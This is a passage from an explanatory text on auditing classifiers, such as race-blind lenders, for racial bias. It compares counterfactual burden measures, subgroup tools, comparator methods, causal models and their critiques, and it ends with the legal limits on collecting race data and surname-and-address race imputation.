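Goethals and colleagues (2023) trained random forests with and without the protected attribute, including on law students' records to predict who would pass the bar exam. When race was an input, switching only race between white and non-white would have changed the prediction from fail to pass for 45 non-white students and 3 white students in the test data. Changes in both directions are possible because a random forest, unlike a weighted sum, can raise some students' scores and lower others' when race is switched the same way. The classifier probably predicted that more non-white students than white students would fail. If so, the counts somewhat exaggerate the difference between the groups, because there were more non-white students whose prediction could change to a pass.

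They then removed race and looked for the input with the highest PreCoF. The table shows how removing that input too affected the gap in favourable predictions, in percentage points.

| Data | Groups compared | Input with the highest PreCoF | Gap without the protected attribute | Gap after also removing that input | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | White and non-white | LSAT score | 14.3 | 7.5 | 0.2 |
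| Young offenders in Catalonia | Locals and foreigners | National group | 11.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| American communities (crime) | Non-Black and Black | Share of children born to parents who never married | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 |

In the Catalan data, national group was an obvious proxy for being foreign, and removing it almost eliminated the gap. (The reported initial gap is 11.9 points, but the published rates of favourable predictions give 6.0, so one of the figures must be wrong.) Removing the LSAT halved the gap with little loss of accuracy, but this is a harder case because someone still has to decide whether a law school may rely on the test.

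The classifier predicted high crime only for communities in the Black group, so the crime result doesn't really compare groups. Even when race was an input, no counterfactual changed race alone. Removing the top-ranked input didn't narrow the gap, probably because closely related inputs remained.

Among the law students, LSAT was the only input that more often made the difference for non-white students. Almost every other input made the difference more often for white students, because rejected white students were closer to the threshold and a single change was more often enough. In COMPAS, a set of American criminal-justice records used to predict reoffending, Goethals and colleagues found that every input made the difference more often for people who weren't African-American. An input with a low or negative PreCoF may therefore still be a proxy for race, since the group it harms may need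 several changes at once.

### How large are the changes?

The second comparison uses burden, the average distance between a group's rejected members and their nearest counterfactuals:

$$\text{Burden}(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}d(x_i,x'_i)$$

G contains only the group's rejected members, xᵢ is one person's original record, and x′ᵢ is that person's nearest counterfactual. *CERTIFAI* finds counterfactuals with a genetic search, which starts from random records that get the desired decision and favours those closest to the person's own. The search may miss the nearest counterfactual and so overstate the distance. If this happened more often for one group, it would create a gap in burden even if the true distances were equal.

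The 2019 preprint of *CERTIFAI* tested a neural network on the Adult census data, with race as an input. The burden was higher for "Black" and "Other" than for the remaining racial categories, but the preprint shows this only in a bar chart. It also reports 99.2% accuracy on test data, whereas Cornacchia and colleagues' models reached at most about 87% on the same dataset. Such a large difference suggests a mistake in the experiment, so the result on race is weak evidence.

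The preprint reports fitness for individuals, both with race held fixed and with race allowed to change. Fitness is 1 divided by the distance to the counterfactual. One person's fitness rose from 0.63 to 0.87 when race could change, so the distance fell by 28%. Another person's fitness stayed at 0.81. The preprint treats this as evidence of fairness, but a high penalty for changing race could also explain it.

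### Scaling can reverse the gap

The distance function affects burden as well as which inputs change. Suppose the neighbourhood lender's distance function is the change in income, in standard deviations, plus a fixed amount if the neighbourhood changes. The lender approves 21% of Black applicants and 48% of white ones. The table shows how the burden depends on that fixed amount.

| Distance added by changing neighbourhood | Burden for Black applicants | Burden for white applicants |
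|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| 2 or more (or neighbourhood frozen) | 1.74 | 0.92 |

If changing neighbourhood adds less than about 0.4 to the measured size of a change, the lender appears to burden white applicants more. It rejects many Black applicants with above-average incomes purely because of where they live, and they need only a small change by this measure. Most of the white applicants it rejects have below-average incomes and live elsewhere, so they have to earn more. In this case, the low measured burden on Black applicants results from the bias against them.

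If 10% of applicants are Black, dividing by the standard deviation would make a change of neighbourhood add 3.3, which gives the last row. So the penalty that keeps neighbourhood out of the explanations increases the gap in burden. An auditor who reads only the explanations might see no sign of the proxy, even though the burdens differ greatly.

The distance function in *CERTIFAI* changed between versions. The 2019 preprint multiplied the total change in numerical inputs by the fraction of inputs that were numerical, and the total change in categorical inputs by the fraction that were categorical. The 2020 version added the two totals without weighting them. Suppose a classifier has six numerical and eight categorical inputs. One group's rejected members need a numerical change of 2.0, while another group's need a numerical change of 0.8 and one change of category. The 2020 formula gives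 burdens of 2.0 and 1.8, but the 2019 formula gives 0.86 and 0.91, which reverses the order of the groups.

### How far each group starts from the threshold

Even if everyone accepts the distance function, burden depends on who is in the rejected group. Suppose the lender that considers only whether applicants earn at least £45,000 rejects Black applicants who earn £30,000 on average and white applicants who earn £40,000 on average. The burdens are £15,000 and £5,000, although everyone faces the same requirement. Like the switching gap, this difference can't show whether the income rule is justified.

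van Rosmalen, van der Steen and colleagues (2022), in *Bursting the Burden Bubble*, constructed two small datasets to compare burden with approval rates. The classifier didn't receive group membership in either. In the first dataset, it approved half of each group, but the burdens were 11.6 and 4.65. In the second, it approved 57% of one group and 67% of the other, yet the group with more approvals had a burden of 11.0, compared with 3.31. They describe these gaps as unfairness that burden can reveal. But they created the gaps by placing one group's rejected members further from the threshold, and the classifier treated people with the same inputs alike.

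Van Rosmalen and colleagues also tested a classifier on a sample of 1,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, again without gender as an input. It gave 96.7% of women and 94.8% of men a favourable prediction, but the burden was 1.38 for women and 0.94 for men. At these rates, only between 33 and 52 customers got an unfavourable prediction, so a few people could account for the gap in burden. They warn that the gap might be a measurement error.

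Burden can also understate a penalty that applies to one group. If incomes follow a bell curve and a lender requires at least the average income, the burden is 0.80 standard deviations. If the lender requires half a standard deviation more from Black applicants, their burden rises by only 0.21, to 1.01. The stricter requirement also rejects applicants just below the new threshold, and the small increases they need lower the group's average.

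One response is to count only people whom the classifier wrongly rejects, and to account for their number. The survey *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes a measure that combines burden with the false-negative rate, the share of people deserving approval who are rejected. Kuratomi, Lee and colleagues multiply the two in *CounterFair* (2024). If a lender rejects 10% of repayers in one group, at an average distance of 1, and 40% in another, at an average distance of 0.5, the weighted burdens are 0.10 and 0.20. The second group's weighted burden is higher, although its ordinary burden is lower. Like the equal opportunity difference, however, this measure needs repayment records that lenders often lack.

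Kuratomi and colleagues found a higher burden for non-white people on Adult and for African-Americans on COMPAS. They show the burdens only in charts. In their main experiment, 395 white and 80 non-white people were wrongly rejected on Adult, and 211 African-American and 73 white people on COMPAS.

Kuratomi and colleagues' program can also choose counterfactuals that make the weighted burden equal across groups, without changing the classifier. They intend this to give fairer advice, but warn that using it alone could hide a classifier's bias. An auditor should generate the counterfactuals independently, because a lender could choose ones that make the burdens look equal.

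### Comparing people within a budget

An average can also hide how the changes are distributed. Kavouras, Tsopelas and colleagues, in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023), give an example of ten employees whom a classifier rejects for promotion, five from each of two racial groups. The changes they need take 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 units of effort in race 0, and 1, 1, 1, 2 and 6 in race 1. The average effort, or burden, is 2.0 for race 0 and 2.2 for race 1, so the classifier seems to disadvantage race 1. But if a change that takes more than 2 units is unrealistic, only 60% of race 0 can get promoted, compared with 80% of race 1, and the classifier seems to disadvantage race 0.

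The program FACTS looks for subgroups in which the changes needed for approval differ between racial groups. It finds combinations of input values that describe enough people in each racial group, such as divorced part-time workers. It then applies the same changes to everyone in the subgroup and compares how many people in each racial group would get the desired decision. It can do this without estimating how hard each change is to make, for example by counting, for each racial group, the changes that would work for at least 30% of its members in the subgroup.

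"Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups" tested its method, FACTS, on a logistic regression trained on Adult, with race as an input. One of the most unequal subgroups consisted of unmarried Americans aged 35 to 41 who worked in the private sector, lived outside a family and had no capital gains or losses. Thirteen changes worked for at least 30% of the white people in this subgroup, but only three worked for that share of the non-white people. But all of these changes involved getting married, so many were variations on one change. The published percentages imply that the subgroup contained 175 white people and only 19 non-white people.

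The size of the gap depended on how much total change was allowed. Getting married counted as 10, because the data records it in two inputs and Kavouras and colleagues gave each a weight of 5. With a limit of 10, the published figures imply that getting married was enough to give 40% of the white people and 16% (3 of 19) of the non-white people a favourable prediction, a gap of 24 percentage points. With a limit of 21, everyone could get a favourable prediction, so there was no gap.

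The average change needed for approval, as measured by the program, was slightly larger for white people, by 0.02. Almost everyone for whom marriage wasn't enough also needed a capital gain of $15,024, but this added only about 0.15 to the total because the program divides a numerical change by the input's range. One white person also had to be older, which added 10 to that person's total and was enough to make the average larger for white people. The average would probably have been larger for non-white people if the capital gain had counted as much as marriage.

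Small numbers were an even greater problem on COMPAS, where race was again an input. One subgroup got an infinite unfairness score because a change in juvenile record worked for 43% of the white defendants, while no change reached the 30% threshold for African-Americans. The percentages imply that the change worked for 3 of 7 white defendants, and that the most effective change for African-Americans worked for 5 of 18, or 28%. Another top-ranked subgroup had 2 white and 6 African-American defendants.

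FACTS ranks thousands of subgroups, so some are likely to show large gaps by chance. Kavouras and colleagues present it as a guide to where auditors should look more closely, and recommend running it with different settings. An auditor could check whether a large gap in a subgroup also appears among new applicants, and should report how many people the subgroup contains.

### Neutralising proxies in each decision

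Instead of searching for whatever change gets a person approved, an auditor can make the same change for everyone and measure the effect on each score. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, published in August 2026, does this by setting the protected attributes and their close proxies to the values of the group with the higher rate of favourable outcomes. The shift for a person with inputs x is

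$$\Delta(x)=s(x)-s(x_{\text{neutral}})$$

where s is the score and x_neutral is the altered record. A negative shift means that the person's actual attributes lowered the score. The audit flags a decision if neutralising them reverses it, and counts a rejection that becomes an approval as harmful.

Although the audit is meant for hiring software, its two datasets contain no hiring decisions. On Adult, an income above $50,000 represents advancing to the next stage of hiring. On COMPAS, the favourable outcome is a low predicted risk of reoffending. Both classifiers were logistic regressions that used race as an input. The Adult classifier also used sex and whether the person was over 40.

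| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 14,653 | 1,584 |
| Attributes neutralised | Race, sex, age over 40 | Race |
| Average shift, white people | +3.55 points | 0 |
| Average shift, comparison group | −4.32 points (non-white) | −1.21 points (African-American) |
| Decisions reversed | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Harmful rejections | 0.90% | 2.65% |
| Ratio of approval rates, before correction | 0.386 | 0.645 |
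| Ratio of approval rates, after correcting flagged decisions | 0.582 | 0.703 |

The ratio is the comparison group's approval rate divided by the white approval rate. American regulators often use 0.80 as a warning level, and both classifiers stayed below it after the correction.

The COMPAS result isolates the direct use of race, which may explain little of the gap in approval rates. The published figures imply that the classifier approved about 77% of white people and 49% of African-Americans. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the African-American rate to about 54%, closing only a sixth of the gap. The other inputs, including age, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, accounted for the rest. The audit had classed these inputs as merit, but some of their effect may come from their correlation with race.

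The Adult figures are harder to interpret because the shifts don't measure the effect of race alone. Changing a white person's race to white has no effect, so the average shift of +3.55 points for white people must come from changing sex or age. The itemised explanations come from a separate linear model that approximates the classifier, and their amounts don't always add up to the actual change in score. For one rejected woman, neutralising all three attributes raised the score by 38.1 points, but the amounts attributed to them total only 21.5.

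The audit reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the harmful rejections, compared with 6% if reviewers chose people by group. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the audit defines a harmful rejection by comparing the same two scores that it uses to calculate the shift. Anyone with both scores can identify all the harmful rejections directly, without ranking the decisions.

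To use this method on a race-blind lender, the auditor has to decide which inputs are proxies. If the auditor counts the marked neighbourhood as a proxy and sets N to 0 for everyone, the audit flags a harmful rejection for 29% of all Black applicants and 2% of all white ones. If the auditor classes neighbourhood as merit instead, every shift is zero and the audit flags nobody.

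## Who is the right comparison person of another race?

When an auditor sets N to 0 for everyone, each applicant from the marked neighbourhood gets a counterpart who lives elsewhere and is otherwise identical. Another auditor might choose a real white applicant with the same income, or estimate what the applicant's whole file would have looked like if they had been white all their life. The same classifier can treat these counterparts differently, so the choice of counterpart can decide the result of the audit.

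The simplest counterpart differs only in race. Popoola and Sheppard object that such a person may hardly exist, because neighbourhood, education and occupation all correlate with race. Suppose 60% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants live in the marked neighbourhood, and the same percentages apply to attending a certain group of schools and to working in a certain industry. If these three traits are independent within each race, 216 of every 1,000 Black applicants have all three, compared with about 1 in 8,000 white applicants. Changing only the race of one of those 216 creates a profile that is very rare in the training data, so even a classifier that uses race may give unpredictable results for it.

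### Same file or same person?

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, distinguish two kinds of comparator, which is the lawyers' word for a counterpart. A *ceteris paribus* ("all else being equal") comparator has nearly the same inputs as the person complaining but a different protected attribute. A *mutatis mutandis* ("with the necessary changes") comparator resembles what that person would have been without the effects of the protected attribute. The two conditions are

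$$d(x,x')\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad d(g(x),x')\le\varepsilon$$

Here x is the complainant's list of inputs, x′ is the comparator's, d is a distance function, and ε is the largest difference the auditor will accept. The function g adjusts the complainant's inputs for the effects of race. If race has no effect on the inputs, g leaves them unchanged and the two conditions are the same.

In one example, a university awards tenure purely on the number of publications. It turns down Clara and Mike, who each have 12 papers, but gives tenure to Vincent, who has 18. Comparing Clara with Mike defeats her claim of discrimination. But if motherhood reduced her output by about six papers, Vincent may be the fairer comparison, and comparing her with him supports her claim.

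Judges also disagree about who the right comparison person is. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employer had fired a gay man, and the US Supreme Court had to decide whether this was sex discrimination. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

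Alvarez and Ruggieri don't claim that either comparator is always right. But for a race-blind classifier, an exact *ceteris paribus* comparison flips only the race attribute, which can't change the decision, so every lender passes. To learn anything, the auditor has to let some inputs differ, and the methods below vary different ones.

### Matching on financial inputs

In their May 2026 study, Popoola and Sheppard let the applicant and the comparison person differ on inputs they consider illegitimate. An expert first lists the financial inputs, which must reflect ability to repay, be legal to use and not be strong proxies for race. Income and credit history normally qualify, but postcode doesn't. The program then searches the other racial group for the real person with the most similar financial inputs and the same recorded outcome. It can leave an applicant unmatched if nobody is close enough.

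The result depends on which variables the expert lists. If income is one of them, a lender can't fail the comparison merely by relying on income, however unequal incomes are between races.

Both people must have the same outcome, which is supposed to make them equally creditworthy, but this is doubtful for mortgages. Public mortgage records contain lenders' decisions, not repayments, so the program probably paired rejected applicants with other rejected applicants. If lenders had wrongly rejected creditworthy Black applicants, the program would have paired them with white applicants who were worse risks, which could hide the bias.

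Popoola and Sheppard used the pairs to test whether a classifier relies on the same inputs for both people. For each pair, they calculated how much each input contributed to each person's score, treated each person's contributions as a vector scaled to length 1, and halved the distance between the two vectors. The result runs from 0, if the scaled contributions are identical, to 1, if they are exactly opposite.

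They tested this on American mortgage records from 2024, comparing white and non-white applicants. They matched on income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio, property value, loan-to-value ratio and loan term. An ordinary neural network gave the two groups favourable predictions at rates only 2.8 percentage points apart, but its average reasoning score was 0.36. By their classification, 51% of applicants got the same prediction as their counterpart for different reasons. Training the network to keep the reasoning similar cut this to 1%. (The new average score was 0.159 according to their results table, or 0.26 according to their text.)

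These scores don't show that the network applied different rules to different races. Suppose a formula gives two inputs equal weight for everyone. One applicant is 0.1 standard deviations above average on the first input, and the counterpart is the same amount above average on the second. They are almost identical, but their reasoning score is 0.71 because different inputs account for their small departures from the average. In Popoola and Sheppard's artificial data, the correct answer depended only on financial inputs unrelated to group, and the ordinary network still scored 0.29. An auditor would probably learn more about racial bias by comparing the decisions within each pair.

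### Pairing whole groups

Matching people one at a time can use the same white applicant as a counterpart again and again. Black and colleagues instead pair whole groups using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another as cheaply as possible. If the groups are the same size, it finds the one-to-one pairing f that minimises the average cost:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c(x_i,f(x_i))$$

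The function c measures how different two people are. Black and colleagues calculate it by adding up the absolute differences between the two people's inputs and squaring the total. For large datasets, they train a neural network to produce approximate counterparts that look like members of the other group.

The output is the set of people whose decision differs from their counterpart's, which Black and colleagues call the flipset. It has two parts: people the classifier rejected although it approved their counterparts, and people it approved although it rejected their counterparts. If the parts are equally large, the groups have equal approval rates, but some subgroups may still fare badly. On artificial hiring data containing only hair length and work experience, the women who did better than their male counterparts had much longer hair than the women who did worse. The women who did worse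 had much less experience than their counterparts, and experience had in fact caused the different decisions. Someone would still have to decide whether the employer was justified in using it.

The cost function and the rule that everyone must have a different counterpart determine this result. With income as the only input, the lowest-cost pairing goes by rank, so the poorest Black applicant is paired with the poorest white one and the richest with the richest. The comparison therefore includes the whole income gap between the groups, whether or not race caused it. In 2019, Black and colleagues found that their method and Kusner and colleagues' causal model led to similar conclusions about a classifier trained on the law-school data.

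### Building a counterpart from a causal model

Kusner and colleagues construct the counterpart in three steps. They first use the person's file to estimate the unobserved causes behind it, such as ability or attitude to risk. They then change the person's race and recalculate every input that depends on race, keeping the unobserved causes the same. The method requires a full set of equations for how the inputs arise, and it produces either a new file or a range of possible ones.

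"Counterfactual Fairness" (2017) gives the hypothetical example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to buy red cars. One racial group also likes red cars but drives no more aggressively than anyone else. A driver from that group has a counterpart of another race who is just as aggressive but less likely to own a red car, so an insurer that charges more for red cars is unfair to that driver even though it never uses race. Adding race to the formula can fix this. In a linear version of the example, a regression on race and car colour can subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race, leaving a measure of aggressiveness.

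Kusner and colleagues assumed that race, sex and an unobserved quantity called knowledge all influenced law students' exam scores and grades. Changing a student's race in this model shifted the predictions of a classifier that received neither race nor sex, though less than it shifted the predictions of one that received both. Predicting from estimated knowledge alone avoided the shift but raised the typical error from 0.894 to 0.929.

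The right comparison person depends on the causal model's equations, which Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that data, even from experiments, generally can't confirm. Suppose Black applicants' incomes follow the same bell curve as white applicants' but shifted half a standard deviation lower. Under one model, every Black applicant would earn half a standard deviation more if they were white. Under another, the order of their incomes would also reverse, so the richest Black applicants would be among the poorest white ones. The second model is absurd, but it fits the incomes exactly as well as the first.

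### Comparing neighbourhoods of people

A single counterpart may also be unrepresentative, so Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, combine a causal model with real decisions about many people. Ordinary situation testing finds the k people in each racial group who are most similar to the complainant and compares the two rejection rates. Alvarez and Ruggieri's method selects people of the complainant's race in the same way, but selects people of the other race by their similarity to the counterpart constructed with the causal model.

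In Alvarez and Ruggieri's artificial lending example, the bank rejects a woman who earns $35,000. The causal model gives her male counterpart a salary of $50,796 and a larger bank balance. The program then compares the rejection rate of women like her with that of men like him, and reports the difference with a confidence interval. The auditor has to supply the decision records, a distance function, the number of people in each comparison group (k) and the causal model. The model must include every common cause of its variables, a condition that Alvarez and Ruggieri say is difficult to test.

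The study tested this on 21,790 law-school applicants, using an invented admissions rule based only on grades and LSAT scores. The rule admitted 0.94% of non-white applicants and 2.58% of white ones. With k set to 50, ordinary situation testing flagged 61 non-white applicants as possible victims of discrimination, and the new method flagged 337. Comparing each applicant only with their constructed counterpart flagged 231.

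The rule treats people with the same score the same way, so even the 61 cases must come from white neighbours whose scores were slightly different. Most of the other cases come from the causal model, which raises the scores that the comparison starts from. It is also unclear how strong the individual cases are. In 2023, Alvarez and Ruggieri counted any positive difference in rejection rates. In 2024, they published the same figures for k = 50 but described the differences as statistically significant, so one description is probably wrong.

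### Six applicants

A small example shows how much the choice of counterpart matters. The lender again uses the score 0.3 × income − 0.6 × N and approves scores of zero or more. These are all its applicants, and all of them would repay:

| Applicant | Race | Income | In the marked neighbourhood? | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Black | −0.9 | Yes | −0.87 | Rejected |
| Bea | Black | −0.3 | Yes | −0.69 | Rejected |
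| Carl | Black | 0.6 | No | 0.18 | Approved |
| Dan | White | −0.2 | No | −0.06 | Rejected |
| Eve | White | 0.1 | No | 0.03 | Approved |
| Finn | White | 1.0 | No | 0.30 | Approved |

Suppose Bea, who is Black, complains about the classifier's decision. The auditor's causal model assumes that being Black lowers income by 0.5 standard deviations, and that Bea would live elsewhere if she were white. For situation testing, the auditor instead compares the classifier's decisions for the two Black people and the two white people most similar to her.

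| Method | Bea's counterpart | Decision for the counterpart | Does the comparison support Bea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute flip | Bea's own file | Rejected | No |
| Matching on income | Dan | Rejected | No |
| Optimal transport | Eve | Approved | Yes |
| Causal model | Income of 0.2, lives elsewhere | Approved | Yes |
| Counterfactual situation testing | Dan and Eve, compared with Ann and Carl | One of two rejected in each group | No |

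Dan's income is closest to Bea's, but optimal transport pairs him with Ann. Pairing Ann with Dan, Bea with Eve and Carl with Finn has a total cost of 5.01, and swapping Dan and Eve would raise it to 5.37. Situation testing is just as sensitive to its settings here. With one neighbour from each group, it would compare Ann, whom the lender rejected, with Eve, whom it approved, and would support a claim of bias against Bea.

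The match with Dan also shows why an auditor should compare scores where possible. The lender rejected both applicants, but Dan was 0.06 short and Bea was 0.69 short, and the neighbourhood accounts for 0.60 of the 0.63 difference. Dan is a good counterpart if Bea's complaint is about the neighbourhood penalty, but if she also thinks the lender should not pass on the effects of unequal incomes, she needs someone like Eve.

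### Can anyone switch race?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2018 that tests of this kind misunderstand race. She and the philosopher Lily Hu developed the objection further in 2020, and Mossé and colleagues, who disagree with it, set it out step by step. To find the effect of one variable in a causal model, we must be able to change it without directly changing the others. This requirement is called modularity, and race doesn't meet it if race is a social category. On that view, being Black in America partly consists in how society treats people with certain names, schools and neighbourhoods, so nobody can change a person's race while keeping all of those things the same.

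Changing only the race in an applicant's file also changes what other parts of the file mean. The name Jamal, or a degree from Howard, a historically Black university, has a different social significance for a white applicant than for a Black one. Hu describes a man and a woman who attend the same job interview with identical CVs, answers, skirts and make-up. They match in every listed respect, but the employer sees a conventionally dressed woman and a man breaking a strong social norm.

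Letting the effects of race change as well doesn't avoid the problem. An arrow from race to neighbourhood in a causal model treats them as separate things, one causing the other. If segregated neighbourhoods are part of what makes race the category it is, that arrow misdescribes the relationship. A modeller who decides which inputs are part of race, which follow from it and which are independent of it is making distinctions that society doesn't supply. In a passage that Alvarez and Ruggieri quote, Kohler-Hausmann writes that identifying discrimination with the effect of race "misrepresents what race is and how it produces effects in the world", and therefore also what makes discrimination wrong.

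Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart raise a broader objection in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. Someone has to choose which imagined worlds count as close to the actual one, and they argue that different choices can lead to contradictory verdicts. Matching and optimal transport have the same problem, because they never switch anyone's race but still need a measure of similarity. One of their criticisms is less convincing, because they describe counterfactual fairness as keeping a person's other features the same, while Kusner and colleagues explicitly recalculate the features that race affects.

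### In defence of causal tests

Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of this in 2017 by treating a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Researchers can, for example, randomise the names on job applications. In a well-known 2004 study, CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names, and researchers have since run larger and more elaborate versions.

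Other defenders say that the perception of race, or signals of it, causes the worse treatment. This explanation works for an employer reading a CV but doesn't carry over easily to a race-blind formula, which involves no perception of race. A proposal by the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow fits such a formula better. They treat race as a "bundle of sticks", so an auditor can change one stick, such as neighbourhood, and measure the effect.

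Mossé and colleagues develop this idea by describing race and its components at two levels. When a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object, "it pecked because the object was red" and "it pecked because the object was crimson" are both true, and they don't conflict as long as each claim has its own causal model. Likewise, one model can contain race and another can contain the names, schools and neighbourhoods that make it up, with an explicit rule linking the two. Changing race then means changing some of its components. This gives a single effect of race only if every way of making the change has about the same effect on the decision, a condition they call causal consistency.

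The neighbourhood lender fails that condition badly, because changing an applicant's neighbourhood alters the score but changing their name or ancestry does not. An auditor can measure the effect of each component, but "the effect of race" has no single value unless someone decides how to combine those effects. Mossé and colleagues accept that such decisions are partly ethical and don't claim to have settled them. They argue that critics should direct their objections at particular causal models, since the framework allows critics to express their disagreement.

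They also argue that a rare counterpart can be the right one. Someone who believes that Black and white graduates of mostly white schools deserve similar opportunities has a reason to compare them, even if few of those graduates are Black. And they describe a different counterfactual, which is how the person would have been treated if their race were the same but race itself had been constituted differently. For the lender, this could mean asking what would happen if race were unrelated to where people live.

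### Leaving race as it is

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich proposed backtracking counterfactuals as an alternative that leaves the person's race and all the causal equations unchanged. These counterfactuals start from a different decision and work backwards to the circumstances that could have led to it. Auditors can then compare the opportunities open to each group, or the effort each would need to get a different decision.

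Suppose an employer hires every majority candidate but only those minority candidates whose qualifications are above average. If qualifications follow the same bell curve in both groups, then across the situations in which a minority candidate gets the job, their qualifications average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. A majority candidate gets the job whatever their qualifications, so the corresponding average is 0. The difference between the two averages reveals the double standard without anyone having to imagine a candidate of another race.

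The auditor has to decide what counts as opportunity, and that choice can reverse the audit's result. Bynum and colleagues tested four predictors on 5,000 students from the law-school data. When opportunity meant the unobserved factors behind exam scores and grades, the counterfactually fair predictor passed, and so did one that guessed at random. When they added the LSAT score itself, every predictor failed, including the random one. Random guesses can't favour anybody, so the second test detected inequality in LSAT scores that existed before any prediction, and an auditor can't assume that a classifier is at fault because it fails. Bynum and colleagues conclude that fairness may require changing the process that produced the inequality.

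Their law-school model also keeps Kusner and colleagues' arrows from race to exam scores. They avoid changing race, but someone who shares Hu's view could still object to the arrows.

### What an auditor can still claim

The objection does not affect claims about the program. Even if neighbourhood is inseparable from race in life, the auditor can still demonstrate the neighbourhood penalty by changing only that entry in the lender's database. The auditor can do the same with recorded race in a classifier that uses it. An attribute flip shows what the program does with that entry, but not how it would have treated the applicant had they been white.

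An auditor with race records can also compare scores, approval rates or burdens between groups without imagining anyone with a different race. Black and colleagues point out that indirect discrimination in Britain and disparate impact in the United States don't require a causal link to the protected attribute, so testing only for such a link could miss some unlawful discrimination.

When the counterpart is a real person, the auditor can state as fact that the lender rejected Bea and approved Eve. The auditor still has to judge whether the two were similar enough for this to be unfair, and should list the inputs that had to match and explain why the others did not.

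"Bea would have got the loan if she had been white" is the claim most vulnerable to the objection. Critics may consider it meaningless, and even its defenders need a causal model to support it. Kusner and colleagues call such models provisional, so an auditor who makes the claim should at least say how far it depends on the model's equations. For example, if Bea would live elsewhere as a white applicant, the lender would approve her only if being Black lowers her income by at least 0.3 standard deviations.

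## What if nobody recorded the applicants' race?

An auditor can change an applicant's neighbourhood and rerun the classifier without knowing anyone's race. But to compare approval rates, burdens or switching gaps, the auditor has to sort applicants into racial groups, and a lender that keeps race out of its classifier may never have recorded it.

Asking the applicants is usually best, although some will be reluctant to answer. Another option is linkage, in which a trusted third party matches its own race records to the lender's decisions and reports only group results, so the lender never sees anyone's race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, consider linkage more transparent and reliable in many cases than inferring race from other data, though they don't measure this. Inferring race, called imputation, usually relies on names and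 addresses. Auditors often resort to it because the law restricts the alternatives.

### What may an auditor collect?

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, American lenders generally may not ask applicants about race. The main exception is mortgage lenders, who must ask. Some small-business lenders will also have to ask from 1 January 2028. In May 2026 the CFPB dropped prices, reasons for denial and detailed racial categories from the data these small-business lenders must collect, all of which an auditor might have wanted.

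Any other lender may ask about race for a self-test, a voluntary check of its own compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It must tell applicants why it is asking, that they don't have to answer, and that it may not discriminate based on their answer or refusal. If it plans to fill in missing answers from appearance or surname, it must disclose that too.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* encourages such tests by making the results privileged. Regulators and applicants generally can't use them to prove a violation of the act, provided the lender corrects any likely violation. The lender can share the results with an outside auditor without losing the privilege, but not publish them. The test must also produce information that the lender couldn't get from its existing records. A statistical analysis of loan files doesn't qualify, so a lender that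 imputes race from names and addresses already on file probably wouldn't get the privilege.

A self-test has to be designed specifically to check compliance with the act, and since April 2026 the CFPB has held that the act doesn't cover disparate impact. An audit that looks only for unintended effects of proxies may therefore no longer count as a self-test. If it doesn't, the lender could lose both the privilege and its permission to ask about race.

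The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, lets providers and deployers of any AI system process sensitive personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but lawmakers restored the requirement that it be strictly necessary, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

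The new permission applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate, and the organisation must record why. It must delete the race data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It may not let other parties access the data, which seems to rule out sending race records to a third party for linkage under this provision. The permission does not require organisations to test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have separate duties concerning bias, but the same law postponed the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

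### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The CFPB has used it to look for discrimination by car lenders, who can't normally ask about race, and it supported a $98 million fine against one of them. In 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator proposed that life insurers test themselves with a version that adds first names. The method applies Bayes' rule to two sets of census figures. If everyone is either Black or white, the probability that a person with surname s in area g is Black is

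$$\frac{b_s\,B_g}{b_s\,B_g+w_s\,W_g}$$

Here b_s and w_s are the Black and white shares of people with that surname, and B_g and W_g are the shares of all Black people and of all white people who live in that area. With more than two races, the denominator has one such product for each race.

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain (invented) surname are Black and 60% are white. As before, 60% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants live in the marked neighbourhood. For someone with this surname who lives there, the probability of being Black is

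(0.40 × 0.60) / (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.05) = 0.24 / 0.27 = 89%

Someone with the same surname who lives elsewhere has a 0.16 / 0.73 = 22% probability of being Black. If the auditor assigns everyone their more probable race, he or she labels people with this surname Black in the marked neighbourhood and white outside it. For these neighbourhoods, the address determines the label whenever between 8% and 70% of people with a surname are Black.

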